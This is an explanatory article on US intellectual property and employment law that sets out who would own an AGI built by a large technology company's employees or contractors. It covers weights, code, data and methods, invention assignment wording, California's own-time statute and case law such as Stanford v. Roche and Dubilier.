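# Who would own an AGI built by employees of a large technology company

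## What there is to own in an AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one. Employees and contractors do most of the building, which raises the legal question of who owns an AGI made by someone who works for a large technology company.

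In nearly every realistic case, an AGI built by a company's employees would belong to the company. Copyright law gives employers what their staff write on the job, employment contracts transfer most of the rest, and the company has the computers. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Salib and Goldstein, likewise says that under the current default rules an AGI would have no legal rights or duties of its own and would be the property of the company that created it, as AI systems are today. The article argues for changing the law so that AGIs can hold property and make contracts themselves.

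The company's ownership is doubtful in some marginal cases, such as when an engineer worked out the decisive idea at home on his own equipment, or a contractor signed a contract that didn't transfer her rights. Lawyers also disagree about whether some parts of an AI system qualify for some kinds of ownership, which could weaken the company's claim against outsiders even where no employee has a better one.

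### AGI as a legal category

The best-known definition of AGI is in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's principles: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison dates the Charter to April 2018 and, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), found its wording unchanged since at least March 2019. OpenAI now puts less stress on AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give more space to current concerns.

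The Charter's test is about performance, so a system could pass it without being conscious. Salib and Goldstein, who borrow the definition, say they do not mean a conscious being or a person in the philosophical sense. The test is also imprecise, because reasonable people could disagree about which work counts, how to measure "most" of it, and how much human help a "highly autonomous" system may have.

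The looseness of the term matters little for ownership, because American law attaches no consequence to reaching AGI. A system that meets the definition still belongs to whoever owned it before. Congress has mentioned AGI only as something to plan for. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, created a committee of senior defence officials to forecast the development of advanced AI. As an analysis in Lawfare points out, the text leaves AGI undefined. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the committee's tasks as developing policy, assessing risks and reporting to Congress by 31 January 2027. None of this changes who owns a system. Companies can agree by contract that reaching AGI will have consequences between them, as OpenAI and Microsoft did for some years, but the contract then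 needs its own definition of AGI.

A court asked to decide who owns an AGI would therefore have no special rule to apply. It would have to decide separately who owns the software, the files, the trade secrets and the machines.

### The parts of a frontier system

Lawyers for AI companies divide their systems in this way. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying its confidential files. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) lists model weights, training data, tuning methods, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and know-how among the things the company protects as trade secrets. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on different terms for OpenAI's confidential research methods than for its model architecture, its weights, the code that runs and adjusts its models, and its rights in data centre hardware and software.

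A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with what its makers need to build and run it. For questions of ownership, it has six parts.

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. Engineers use training code to produce the weights, and serving code to load them onto machines and answer users' requests. The data is the text, images and other records from which the model learns, including examples written specially to refine its behaviour. Methods and know-how include knowing which data to mix in what proportions, which settings to use, and which promising ideas failed. Researchers carry much of this in their heads. The computing hardware consists of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The outputs are whatever the system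 produces, which for an AGI might include drug designs or the code of its own successor.

Different parties can easily end up with these parts. A rival with the weights and some serving code could run the AGI right away, but might struggle to build the next version. A rival with only the methods would have to train its own model, so the methods are valuable mostly to those who can afford the training. xAI puts the cost of developing an advanced model at more than hundreds of millions of dollars, and alleges that the information Li took could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. xAI is suing for theft, so it has every reason to give high figures.

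### Four kinds of right

No single title covers all six parts. An AGI would be subject to several rights, created under different laws and lasting for different periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Law* (2026) describes four main federal forms of intellectual property: copyrights, patents, trade secrets and trademarks. Trademarks protect names and logos, so they could stop a competitor from calling its product Grok but would give nobody a claim to the model. The other three matter here, as do rights under contracts.

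Copyright protects original expression, such as a book or a computer program, from the moment its author records it. Nobody has to apply for it, although an American owner must register the work before suing. The author is the first owner unless the work is "made for hire", which the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* says includes anything an employee creates within the scope of the job. The employer owns that work. Copyright in an individual's work lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A work made for hire is protected for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever is shorter, so training code that an employee writes in 2026 and the company never publishes would stay in copyright until 2146. During that time the owner can forbid others to copy, distribute or adapt the work, subject to exceptions such as fair use. Section 102 of the copyright title of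 the U.S. Code excludes every idea, process, system and method of operation from protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 61* applies this rule to software by excluding a program's algorithms, logic and system design, so a competitor who learns how a training method works can write new code for it without infringing copyright.

A patent can protect the method itself if it is new, useful and non-obvious, and is not an abstract idea or a law of nature. The right to a patent belongs first to the human inventor, but most employed inventors have agreed to transfer it. The government grants a patent only after an examination that may take several years, and the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Protection normally ends 20 years after filing. Until then, the holder can forbid anyone to make, use or sell the invention in the United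 States or import it, including someone who thought of it independently. The U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* describes the grant as a right "to exclude others". A patent on one step in training an AGI therefore does not entitle its holder to train one, because somebody else may hold a patent on the next step.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not generally know it, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. It can cover formulas, code, designs and, in xAI's view, nearly everything xAI develops. The owner doesn't need to apply for protection. The first owner is whoever has rightful title to the information, which is normally the company for work done inside one. Protection has no fixed term, but the US Patent and Trademark Office's (USPTO) *Trade secret policy* makes clear that it ends as soon as one of the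 conditions fails, so publishing a secret can destroy it. The owner can take legal action against "misappropriation", which under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) includes acquiring the secret by theft, bribery or a breach of confidence, and knowingly using or disclosing it after such a breach. Congress expressly left reverse engineering and independent derivation lawful. The USPTO explains that two laboratories that separately discover the same training method can both hold it as a trade secret, and neither can stop the other from using it.

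A company can patent a training method or keep it secret. Patenting the method means publishing it, and rivals in countries where the company has no patent may then use it freely. If the company keeps it secret, a rival may still discover it. Secrecy is attractive, though, because methods change within months and patents take years to obtain.

A contract right is a claim against someone who has made a promise, and the person who received the promise holds it from the start. It can cover almost anything the parties choose, including information that no other law protects, and it lasts as long as they agree it should. But it generally binds only the parties, so a stranger who finds a copy of the weights has broken no promise. xAI, for example, requires each employee to sign an agreement to keep its information confidential during and after employment, return all materials on leaving, delete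 copies from personal devices and let the company check. A contract can also transfer ownership of some other right through a term called an assignment, which is how companies acquire most of the patents on their employees' inventions.

The table below matches these rights to the parts of the system. Physical machines have their own entry because ordinary property law covers them.

| Part | Rights most likely to apply | What remains open to others |
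|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trade secret and contract; lawyers dispute whether copyright applies | Training an equivalent model independently |
| Training and serving code | Copyright, trade secret and contract; sometimes patent | Writing different code for the same algorithm, unless a patent covers it |
| Data | Trade secret in the collection; contract; copyright in individual works, which outsiders often hold | Gathering the same facts from public sources |
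| Methods and know-how | Trade secret and contract, or patent if the company discloses the method | Independent discovery, unless a patent covers the method |
| Computing hardware | Ordinary ownership or a lease; patents on chip designs | Buying or renting other machines |
| Outputs | Contract with users; trade secret while private; copyright or patent only with enough human contribution | Using published material that no copyright or patent covers |

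A company's position is strong mostly because its rights overlap. If a court held that copyright did not cover weights, the company could still sue a thief under trade secret law and a disloyal employee under contract. But the company must also hold every right that someone could use to stop it. Someone who owned a patent on one essential training method could ask a court to order the company to stop using the method or pay for it, though they would not own the AGI and could not demand a copy of the weights.

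### Ownership, licence and control

Owning the rights to a model, having permission to use it, and being able to run it or shut it down are different things. OpenAI owns the intellectual property in its models, and Microsoft has a licence, or permission, to use it. Under the April 2026 terms that Willison quotes, the licence runs through 2032 and is non-exclusive, so OpenAI may license others too. If a Microsoft data centre holds a copy of an OpenAI model, OpenAI is still the owner, and Microsoft may use the copy within the terms of its licence. But the people who administer the servers have the practical power to run the model or shut it down, even if a court would later rule against them.

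Statutes do not always distinguish owners from licensees. Federal trade secret law defines the "owner" of a secret to include someone who holds a licence in it, which may let a licensee sue a thief without being the owner in the everyday sense.

Control is legal as well as physical. The corporation would own its AGI, but people would act on its behalf. Salib and Goldstein expect the company's leaders to make essentially all the decisions about an AGI, with the force of law behind them, and those leaders need not own much of the company. Employees may own some of it without having any say over the model. According to xAI's complaint, Li received shares as part of his pay and sold about $7 million of them. The shares gave him a stake in the company but not title to its model, Grok.

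### Three cases

How these rules apply to a person depends on where, when and under what agreement they worked. Three imaginary people, all connected with the same large technology company in California, cover most of the possibilities.

The company employs Ana, a researcher, to work on its most capable model. On her first day she signed an agreement that assigns her inventions to the company and requires her to keep its secrets. She works on its premises with its code, data and chips. One of her training runs produces a system that meets the Charter's definition of AGI.

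Ben is an engineer at the same company and signed the same agreement. On weekdays he maintains serving code. At weekends he develops a training method at home, using his own computer and cloud computing he pays for himself. Nobody at work asked him to do this. He could hardly train a conventional frontier model on his salary at the costs xAI describes, but he might plausibly have a method that makes training far cheaper, and perhaps a small model that demonstrates it. If the company's AGI turns out to need that method, owning the method becomes very valuable.

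Chloe is a self-employed engineer with several clients. The company pays her under a contract for services to write part of the training code for Ana's model, and her code ends up in the finished system. A company automatically owns a contractor's work as a work made for hire only for certain types of commissioned work, so Chloe may still own the copyright in her code unless her contract transfers it.

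## How an employee's work becomes the company's property

Ana's company would own the copyright in most of her code even if she had never signed anything. It would have a weaker claim to her inventions, because patent rights initially belong to the inventor. Technology companies therefore have new employees sign an invention assignment agreement, usually on or before the first day. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Stanford University lost a patent case over HIV tests because its form used "agree to assign" instead of "hereby assign".

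### What the company owns without a contract

Under section 201(b) of the U.S. Copyright Act, the employer is the author of a work made for hire and also owns it, unless both sides have signed a document that leaves the rights with the employee. Ana is therefore not legally the author of the training code she wrote. An author who signs away a copyright can usually cancel the transfer after 35 years, but Congress excluded works made for hire from that rule, so neither Ana nor her heirs could ever reclaim the code.

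The employer can claim only work within the scope of the job. Courts usually ask whether the company hired the person to do that kind of work, whether she did it substantially within the authorised time and place, and whether she did it at least partly to serve the employer. Work done at home can still fall within the job. In Miller v. CP Chemicals (1992), a laboratory supervisor had written a program at home, in his own time and without extra pay, to do calculations for the company's products. A federal court in South Carolina held that the company owned the program. The company would likewise own Ana's fix for a bug in the training run, even if she wrote it at home at night.

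Inventions are harder for an employer to claim, because paying someone a salary does not by itself transfer her patent rights. But a company that hired someone to solve a particular problem can claim the solution, under what lawyers call the hired-to-invent rule. In Standard Parts v. Peck (1924), a maker of springs and axles had agreed to pay Peck $300 a month, plus bonuses, to develop a process and machinery for making the front spring of Ford cars. Peck patented the invention in his own name and sued the company's successor for infringement. The Supreme Court held that the invention belonged to the employer because it had paid Peck to develop it.

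Nine years later, in United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp. (1933), the Court declined to extend the rule to everyone employed in research. Francis Dunmore and Percival Lowell worked in the radio section of the Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, where they were assigned to work on aircraft radio. On their own initiative, but with their superiors' knowledge, they used the laboratory to work out how to run radio sets on mains electricity instead of batteries, and they patented their inventions. The government sued for the patents and lost because nobody had hired or assigned the two men to make those inventions, and general employment in research did not oblige them to hand over whatever they discovered.

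The government could claim at most a "shop right", which is an employer's right to keep using, free of charge, an invention that an employee made with the employer's time, tools or materials. An employer with only a shop right can't license the invention or stop others from using it, and can generally transfer the right only along with the whole business. Suppose the company had only a shop right in Ana's decisive training method. It could train its AGI with the method, but Ana could patent the method and license it to a competitor, if she could do so without breaking her duty to keep the company's secrets.

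Whether Ana was hired to invent would depend more on her instructions than on her job title. "Research scientist" describes a field of work, which helps her under Dubilier, but managers also give researchers specific problems to solve. In Teets v. Chromalloy (1996), an employer told an engineer with a general job to solve a particular manufacturing problem for a jet engine part, and he spent most of his time on it. The Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all American patent appeals, ruled for the employer. If Ana's manager asked her to find a cheaper way to train the model and she found one, a court would probably rule for the company too. She would have a better case if her task was to clean data and she invented a new chip design.

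Even if the company won on this point, Ana would still hold legal title to the patent. The hired-to-invent rule obliges her to transfer it, but it stays in her name until she signs it over or a court orders the transfer. A company in a hurry to deploy or license an AGI would not want to depend on a lawsuit about what a manager asked for in a meeting two years earlier.

Under California Labor Code section 2860, everything that an employee acquires "by virtue of his employment", apart from pay, belongs to the employer. This rule fits files, data and confidential information well, such as the weights that Ana's training run writes to the company's disks, which she can access only through her job. But a careful company would not rely on it for patents, because an inventor creates an idea rather than acquiring it from anyone. Section 2870 also limits which inventions an employer may claim by contract,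 and those limits would have little point if section 2860 had already given the employer everything.

### The agreement Ana signed

A technology company wants every employee to sign an invention assignment, including those whose inventions look unimportant. In Joel on Software's *Developers' side projects*, a software founder explains that investors and buyers ask for a signed assignment from everyone who has ever worked at a company. He imagines a $350 million acquisition held up because one man who worked there in 1998 never signed and can now demand as much money as he likes.

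Patent law gives that man real power if he helped to make an invention. Each co-owner of a patent may use and license all of it without asking the others or sharing the money. In Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical (1998), a technician had contributed to two of a patent's 55 claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. He had never assigned his rights, and the Federal Circuit held that he co-owned the entire patent. He had licensed it to the company Ethicon was suing, so the suit failed. Dozens of people may contribute to a method for training an AGI, and if one of them had kept his share of the patent, a rival would need a licence only from him.

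Xuechen Li signed xAI's employee agreement on 26 February 2024, the day he started work there. When xAI accused him of taking its files, it based part of its case on that agreement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* cites it by name and date. xAI later attached several employees' agreements to its complaint against OpenAI. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, these cover confidentiality, non-disclosure and the assignment of inventions. Because both suits concern secrets, the public argument has mostly been about the confidentiality terms. The ownership terms in such agreements vary little between American companies, and law firms' guides and securities filings give typical wording.

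The definition of "inventions" covers much more than what can be patented. xAI's includes trade secrets, ideas, software, data, know-how and "any other work product of any nature", together with the intellectual property rights in all of it. It doesn't name weights, but they are plainly data or work product. Ana's notes on which experiments failed would count as know-how. A definition this broad protects the company against uncertainty about the law. If a court decided that copyright didn't cover weights, Ana could not argue that she had therefore kept them, because a contract can transfer whatever rights exist without specifying their type.

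The list also includes a narrower category, "Company Inventions". Drafters generally use a term like this for the inventions that the employee hands over, so that she can keep others. The usual test is timing, according to the *Primer on California Proprietary Information and Inventions Agreements*, a guide for start-ups by the law firm Perkins Coie. The employee transfers whatever she makes, conceives, develops or "reduces to practice", alone or with others, while she works for the company. Reducing an invention to practice means building it and showing that it works, or describing it fully in a patent application. Together, these verbs cover an idea that Ana has in March, a colleague codes in June and nobody tests until October.

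The assignment clause then transfers ownership to the company. In one agreement filed with US securities regulators and collected in the database CapEdge, the employee states that "I agree to assign, and hereby do assign" all rights in her inventions throughout the world, "without additional compensation". In the United States, an employee's existing salary can count as payment for her inventions, so Ana would have no claim to a share of the profits from an AGI unless the company had promised her one, for example through stock.

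A company can't patent or protect an invention it has never heard of, so employees also promise to report what they invent. Perkins Coie describes a written disclosure that covers inventions from before the job, during it and for a set period afterwards, usually six months. The employee must report even inventions that she believes California law lets her keep, because the company can't check whether an exception applies to something it hasn't seen. The company promises to keep the reports confidential, but the arrangement is still uncomfortable for the employee, who has to describe her private project to the party most likely to claim it.

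New employees also list the inventions they already own. In the common form reproduced in Law Insider's *Developed IPR Owned by JBT Sample Clauses*, an employee who attaches no list declares that she has no earlier inventions related to the company's business. If she later builds an invention she owns into a company product, the company receives a free, permanent, irrevocable and non-exclusive licence to it.

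Suppose Ana wrote an optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the weights, during her doctorate, and put it on her list. If she later uses it to train the AGI, the company may keep using it forever, but she still owns it and can license it to a competitor. If she left the list blank, the optimiser wouldn't automatically become the company's, but she would have to explain to a court why she had signed a statement that it didn't exist. Her university might also own it, in which case she had no right to license it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, similarly warns investors in its 2026 share-offering document, the *S-1/A*, that former employers may accuse its staff of bringing confidential information with them.

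Because patents take years to obtain, the company often needs help from people who have left. A second agreement in CapEdge requires the employee to sign documents and take other steps to register and enforce the company's rights, during the job and afterwards, at the company's expense. She also agrees to "irrevocably appoint" the company as her attorney-in-fact, which gives it legal authority to sign for her. The appointment is "coupled with an interest", which means that she can't cancel it, because it protects a right the company already has. If Ana stops answering the company's letters, it can sign the transfer documents in her name.

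Companies do not always get every agreement signed. SpaceX tells investors that its policy is to have employees and contractors sign confidentiality agreements, but that it may fail to get one from everybody. A company that hires quickly could miss an invention assignment in the same way. The default rules would then apply, so the company would own the copyright in that employee's code but might not own the patent rights to her inventions.

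### "Agree to assign" and "hereby assign"

If an employment contract says that an employee "agrees to assign" her inventions, she has only promised to sign another document later, and the company has to go to court if she refuses. The company needs no further document if the contract says she "hereby assigns" her future inventions. The law firm Perkins Coie advises start-ups to use "hereby assigns" because a court could read "agrees to assign" as a transfer that hasn't happened yet.

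The Federal Circuit established the effect of the second wording in FilmTec v. Allied-Signal (1991). John Cadotte had worked at the Midwest Research Institute on membranes that remove salt from water. The US government funded the research under a contract in which the institute "agrees to grant and does hereby grant" the government the rights in resulting inventions. Cadotte then left for FilmTec, which he had helped found, applied for a patent on a membrane and assigned his rights to FilmTec. When FilmTec sued Allied-Signal for infringement, Allied-Signal replied that FilmTec didn't own the patent.

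The court reasoned that nobody can transfer an invention that does not exist yet, but a person can transfer the expectation of one. Once the invention exists and someone applies for a patent, the title passes automatically under the earlier document, and the inventor has nothing left to transfer. So if Cadotte had invented the membrane at the institute and had granted the institute his rights, those rights had passed through the institute to the government before he signed them over to FilmTec. The court sent the case back to have the facts determined. In a related case the next year, it found that he had made the invention at the institute and that the government owned it.

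In Stanford v. Roche, one researcher had signed agreements with both wordings. Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow in 1988 and signed a form in which he agreed to assign his inventions to the university. To learn a technique for copying DNA, he spent several months at Cetus, a nearby company that was developing it. Cetus had him sign a visitor's agreement under which he "will assign and do hereby assign" inventions he made as a consequence of his access to the company. While there, he devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. He then returned to Stanford, tested the method with colleagues and signed assignments to the university, which obtained patents. Meanwhile, Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus and sold HIV tests, and Stanford sued Roche in 2005.

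Stanford lost even though it had employed Holodniy throughout and he had signed its form first. In 2009 the Federal Circuit held that the Stanford form was only a promise to assign his rights in the future, so he still had them when he visited Cetus. Under the Cetus form, those rights passed to Cetus as soon as he made the invention, and he had nothing left to transfer when he later signed Stanford's formal assignment. Stanford couldn't sue Roche over the patent because Roche held Holodniy's share.

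The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2011, when seven of the nine justices rejected Stanford's argument that a federal law on publicly funded research gave it the inventions automatically. The majority did not review the Federal Circuit's reading of the two forms, but Justice Breyer discussed it in his dissent. He pointed out that before FilmTec, courts had generally treated a contract about a future invention as giving the other side only a right to ask for a transfer, and he thought the newer approach "seems to make too much of too little". Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the majority about the result, shared his doubts about FilmTec.

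The Federal Circuit's rule has some merit, because a company with thousands of engineers can rely on one signature from each and doesn't have to find a former employee for every new patent. But an employer with an old form may lose an invention it paid for to a host with a better-drafted visitor's agreement. The rule also remains open to challenge. Crouch, in *Decoding Patent Ownership beginning with Core Principles*, notes that in Core Optical v. Nokia, a 2024 case about an engineer's doctoral research, one side asked the Federal Circuit in its brief to narrow or overrule FilmTec. The court decided the appeal without addressing that request.

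Judges still read these clauses literally. The University of Michigan's bylaws provided that certain patents from its employees' work "shall be the property of the University". In Omni MedSci v. Apple (2021), Apple argued that this wording made the university the owner of a professor's patents, so the professor's company had no right to sue Apple over them. The Federal Circuit held that the bylaw described who should end up owning the patents but did not transfer them, so the professor had been free to assign them to his company.

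For Ana, the danger is signing a second agreement. Suppose her employment contract used Stanford's wording, and her employer sent her for six months to a chip designer that had visitors sign a form like Cetus's. If she worked out the decisive training method there, the chip designer could own the patent rights, and her employer would have only a claim against Ana for breaking her promise. If her employment contract instead said "hereby assign", her employer would normally own the patent rights, because she would have had none left to give the chip designer.

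The earlier document does not always take priority. Under 35 U.S.C. § 261, an assignment not recorded with the patent office can be void against a later buyer who paid for the rights without notice of it. A rival AI company that hired Ana would struggle to use this protection for an invention from her old job, because it would know that large technology companies have their researchers sign such assignments.

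### Ideas that Ana has in the shower or never writes down

One morning before work, Ana realises how to train a model with far less computing power. Copyright does not cover ideas, but she may already have completed the important step in patent law, which is conception. The Federal Circuit describes conception as forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. If she has only a hunch that needs months of experiments, she hasn't conceived the invention yet and will probably do so later, at work.

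Her agreement covers the idea in either case, because she conceived it while she was an employee and it concerns the work the company pays her to do. Companies draft the agreement this way because nobody can prove where an idea came from. Joel on Software gives the example of a game designer who invents seven games in a year and then claims four as her own, saying she thought of them between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. The essay argues that an employer that pays for invention wants to buy all of it, including ideas that come to people "in the shower" or on a mountain. California's own-time exception is unlikely to help Ana, because her idea relates directly to her employer's business.

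An employee could try keeping her idea to herself. Evan Brown, a programmer at the Texas telecommunications company DSC (later part of Alcatel), did roughly that. He believed he had found a way to convert old machine code automatically into a modern programming language, a problem he had been thinking about since before he joined the company. He hadn't written the solution down. In 1996 he told DSC about it, but they couldn't agree on terms. When he refused to reveal the details, DSC fired him and sued, relying on the invention agreement he had signed in 1987.

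Brown argued that thoughts in his head were not an invention, and that they belonged to him even if they were. A Texas trial judge ruled that the company owned the idea and ordered Brown to disclose it. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 2004, in the case usually known as Alcatel v. Brown. The ruling doesn't bind California courts, and Texas has no own-time statute like California's. But the Texas courts based their decisions on the contract, and Ana has signed a similar one. Her idea about how to train her employer's main product is, if anything, closer to her job than Brown's was to his.

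Owning an unwritten idea is of little use to a company until the employee who had it explains it. A court can order Ana to describe her method and punish her if she refuses, but neither the judge nor the company can tell whether she has left out the step that makes it work. She could also resign and apply for a patent months later, as though she had just thought of the method.

Some employers try to prevent this by claiming inventions made after an employee leaves, but California limits such claims. In Whitewater West v. Alleshouse (2020), an engineer left a company that designed surfing attractions for water parks and then helped invent new ones. His contract gave the company later inventions that resulted from his work there. The Federal Circuit held the clause void under section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids most contracts that stop people from working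 in their trade.

A milder clause can be enforceable. The International Bar Association's *Navigating post-employment patent assignment agreements and the burden of proof* describes a patent suit in which Samsung argued that the plaintiff, Headwater, had no right to sue because of a clause in an old employment agreement. The clause covered inventions in patent applications filed within a year after the employee left, and Headwater replied that California law made it void. *Invention assignment agreement nearly blocks path to major jury award* (Choi and McMillin, 2025) reports that the court accepted such a clause as long as it only creates a presumption that the former employer owns the invention, which the inventor can rebut by showing that she conceived it after she left.

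If Ana's agreement has a clause like this and she files for a patent eight months after resigning, she would have to show that she had the idea after her last day. Inventors who claim an early date, usually to get ahead of a rival, normally need evidence beyond their own word. Choi and McMillin note that the court did not require such evidence from an inventor who claimed a later date. Ana's testimony might therefore be enough, unless the company found the idea in her old messages or her conversations with its AI models.

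## An AGI built in an employee's own time

Under the agreement Ben signed, the company would claim anything he invented while he worked there. California protects some inventions employees make in their spare time, but not those related to the employer's business. A new way to train AI models is plainly related to the business of a company that trains them. Ben would therefore probably lose the rights to his method even if he worked it out entirely at home, although he might keep the copyright in his code.

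### What Ben could afford to build

Ben could not train a frontier model from scratch by conventional methods. If he spent $50,000 a year on computing, he would need 4,000 years to spend $200 million, which is at the low end of xAI's estimate for an advanced model. Some of xAI's costs are presumably for staff and failed experiments, but even a training run at a tenth of that price would take him 400 years to fund.

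He could still do useful research. A powerful AI chip cost roughly $3 an hour to rent in 2025, so $50,000 would run eight of them continuously for about three months. With those he could test a new training method on small models, or adapt an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. He could also write an agent, a program that lets an existing model use tools and work through long tasks by itself.

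If Ben did build an AGI in his spare room, it would probably be an agent based on someone else's model. Ben could own only what he had added, and the model's licence would govern the rest. A better training method would be worth most to companies with enough chips to use it at full scale, including his employer.

### The test in California's Labor Code

An invention agreement can't transfer everything an employee makes. Under the statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2870*, an employee keeps an invention that meets four conditions:

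1. The employee developed it entirely in their own time.
2. The employee did not use the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets.
3. It did not relate to the employer's business, or to its "actual or demonstrably anticipated research or development", when the employee conceived it or reduced it to practice.
4. It did not result from any work the employee did for the employer.

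Legislators wrote the last two conditions as exceptions to the employee's protection, but the company can enforce the agreement if Ben fails any one of the four. Charles Tait Graves, a lawyer who surveyed American court decisions on these disputes, found that employees rarely win. He describes the California law as giving employers six separate ways to win.

The company would have to show that Ben's agreement covers his invention. Ben would then have to prove that he meets the conditions, because Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2872* places the burden of proof on the employee. Cloud computing bills and dated notes could show when he worked and on whose machines. He would find it harder to prove that his method was unrelated to the company's research plans, since he may not know all of them.

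Employers must also tell employees in writing about section 2870 when they sign. Caltech prints the section in its patent agreement. A company that omits the notice may face little consequence. In Whitewater v. Alleshouse, the case about surfing attractions, the trial judge observed that the law sets no penalty for the omission and did not treat it as decisive. The appeal court decided the case on other grounds.

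Graves counted eight states with laws of this kind in 2018: California, Delaware, Illinois, Kansas, Minnesota, North Carolina, Utah and Washington. Minnesota passed the first in 1977, and New York added its own in 2023. In 2001, Nevada instead made the employer the owner of inventions directly related to an employee's work, even if the employee had signed no assignment. Graves adds that companies often copy the structure of the protective laws into their contracts in states that have none, so an engineer in Texas may have similar rights under her contract.

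### Why almost any AGI would relate to the business

Ben maintains the code that serves the company's models and doesn't train them. He might argue that a training method is unrelated to his employer's business as he knows it. A federal court in California rejected a similar argument in Cadence v. Bhandari (2007). Quimbee's *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Bhandari* explains that ownership of the patent depended on whether the invention related to the business of LSI, the inventor's employer. According to Graves, the inventor's side argued that his own department didn't do that kind of work. The court replied that section 2870 isn't limited to the employee's department.

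In an earlier case, Cubic v. Marty (1986), an employee showed his company a manuscript describing an invention. The company provided money and staff to help develop the circuitry, but he secretly patented the idea for himself and then offered the company a licence. A California appeals court held that the company owned the invention because it related to the company's business, whether or not he had thought of it in his own time. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel cites both cases in *Brilliant Idea. Now Who Owns the Patent?* as examples of courts reading "related to" broadly.

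Uncertainty about which projects relate to a company's business also favours large companies. Joel on Software asks whether hot air balloons relate to Google's business, given that Google once put an internet router in one, and whether accounting software relates to the business of a firm that makes legal software. It concludes that a judge or jury would have to decide, and that most employees will give up their side projects rather than find out. Graves describes an employee whose project happens to match something the company is trying in an office across the country. As of 2018, he had found no reported decision on whether it matters that the employee didn't know about the company's work.

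Ben's employer could easily connect a method for training AI models cheaply to its business, because it trains such models and its researchers are looking for such a method. An agent built on an open-weight model would be no safer from the company's claim, because the company presumably sells agents or plans to.

Ben's position would be much better at a company that did no AI research. Suppose he worked for a firm that sells payroll software and buys its AI from others. The firm could still argue that an AGI relates to every business, since by definition it can do most economically valuable work. But that argument is too broad. If a court accepted it, employees could keep hardly any general-purpose tools they built, since a tool like a spreadsheet is also useful to nearly every company. The firm would have a stronger claim if Ben's agent were particularly good at payroll.

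The payroll firm's claim also depends on when it began AI research. If it began while Ben was still getting the method to work, it could probably claim his invention, because an invention need only relate to the business at conception or at reduction to practice. It could not base a claim on research it began a year after he had finished. "Demonstrably anticipated" research presumably requires evidence such as a budget, a plan or a recruitment drive, and a remark by the chief executive that AI is the future would be weak evidence.

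Some companies define the employer in their contracts to include affiliates, which are separate companies under common ownership. Graves thinks it is unclear whether an employer can claim an invention that relates only to an affiliate's business. SpaceX owns xAI, so a rocket engineer there who built an AI model at home could face this question.

### Nights, weekends and "own time"

An employer's claim can also fail because its contract covers too little. Section 2870 limits what an agreement can transfer, but an agreement may transfer less. Mattel, the maker of Barbie, learned this in its dispute over Bratz dolls. Carter Bryant, a Mattel designer, took his idea for the dolls to a competitor, MGA, while he still worked there. WIPO's *Barbie and Bratz* quotes his agreement with Mattel, which assigned inventions that he conceived or reduced to practice "at any time during my employment by the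 Company".

The trial judge thought this clearly included nights and weekends. Judge Kozinski disagreed in *Mattel v. MGA Entertainment* (2010). He found that the words could refer to the whole period of Bryant's employment or only to working hours, "possibly including lunch and coffee breaks" (quoted by the law firm Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein). He held that a jury should have decided which. At the new trial, the jury rejected Mattel's claim that the dolls infringed its copyrights, as Kozinski recounted when the parties returned to his court (*Mattel, Inc. v. MGA Entertainment, Inc.*).

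The ruling may not help Ben much. Kozinski also faulted Mattel's contract for not listing "ideas" among the things it transferred, and xAI's agreement does list them. A company can deal with the other ambiguity by writing "including nights and weekends". Graves finds the decision poorly reasoned, partly because the court did not analyse section 2870.

The appeal court also cancelled an order transferring MGA's whole portfolio of Bratz trademarks to Mattel, because even if Mattel owned Bryant's first ideas, MGA's own efforts had created most of the brand's value. If Ben took an early idea to a start-up, and the start-up spent years and a lot of money turning it into an AGI, his old employer might similarly own the idea without being entitled to the finished system.

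In *Core Optical Technologies, LLC v. Nokia Corporation* (2024), the Federal Circuit considered what counts as an employee's own time. Mark Core worked for the engineering company TRW, whose agreement let him keep inventions he developed "entirely on my own time", subject to conditions like those in section 2870. During the 1990s TRW paid his doctoral tuition and gave him a stipend and full benefits, while he continued to do some ordinary work there for a salary. In his doctoral research he invented a way to send more information through an optical fibre, and he took care not to work on it during his TRW hours or with TRW's equipment. He later transferred the patent to his own company, Core Optical, which sued Nokia and others for infringement.

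Nokia replied that TRW had owned the invention from the start. The trial judge agreed, because TRW had funded the research. On appeal, two of the three judges found the wording ambiguous. Core could spend any particular hour as he liked, which made the time his own in one sense, but he had to pursue the research to keep the money. The third judge, Mayer, would have ruled for Nokia because TRW had paid for the degree and the invention related to its business.

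The majority told the trial court to look for evidence of what TRW and Core had intended. A project manager had apparently told Core that Core owned the patent, and TRW and its successor had made no claim to it for years. The trial court could also consider industry custom and a California rule under which courts interpret an unclear contract against the employer that wrote it. But Nokia's law firm, Alston & Bird (2025), announced in October 2025 that the trial court had dismissed all the claims because Core Optical had no standing, or legal right to sue.

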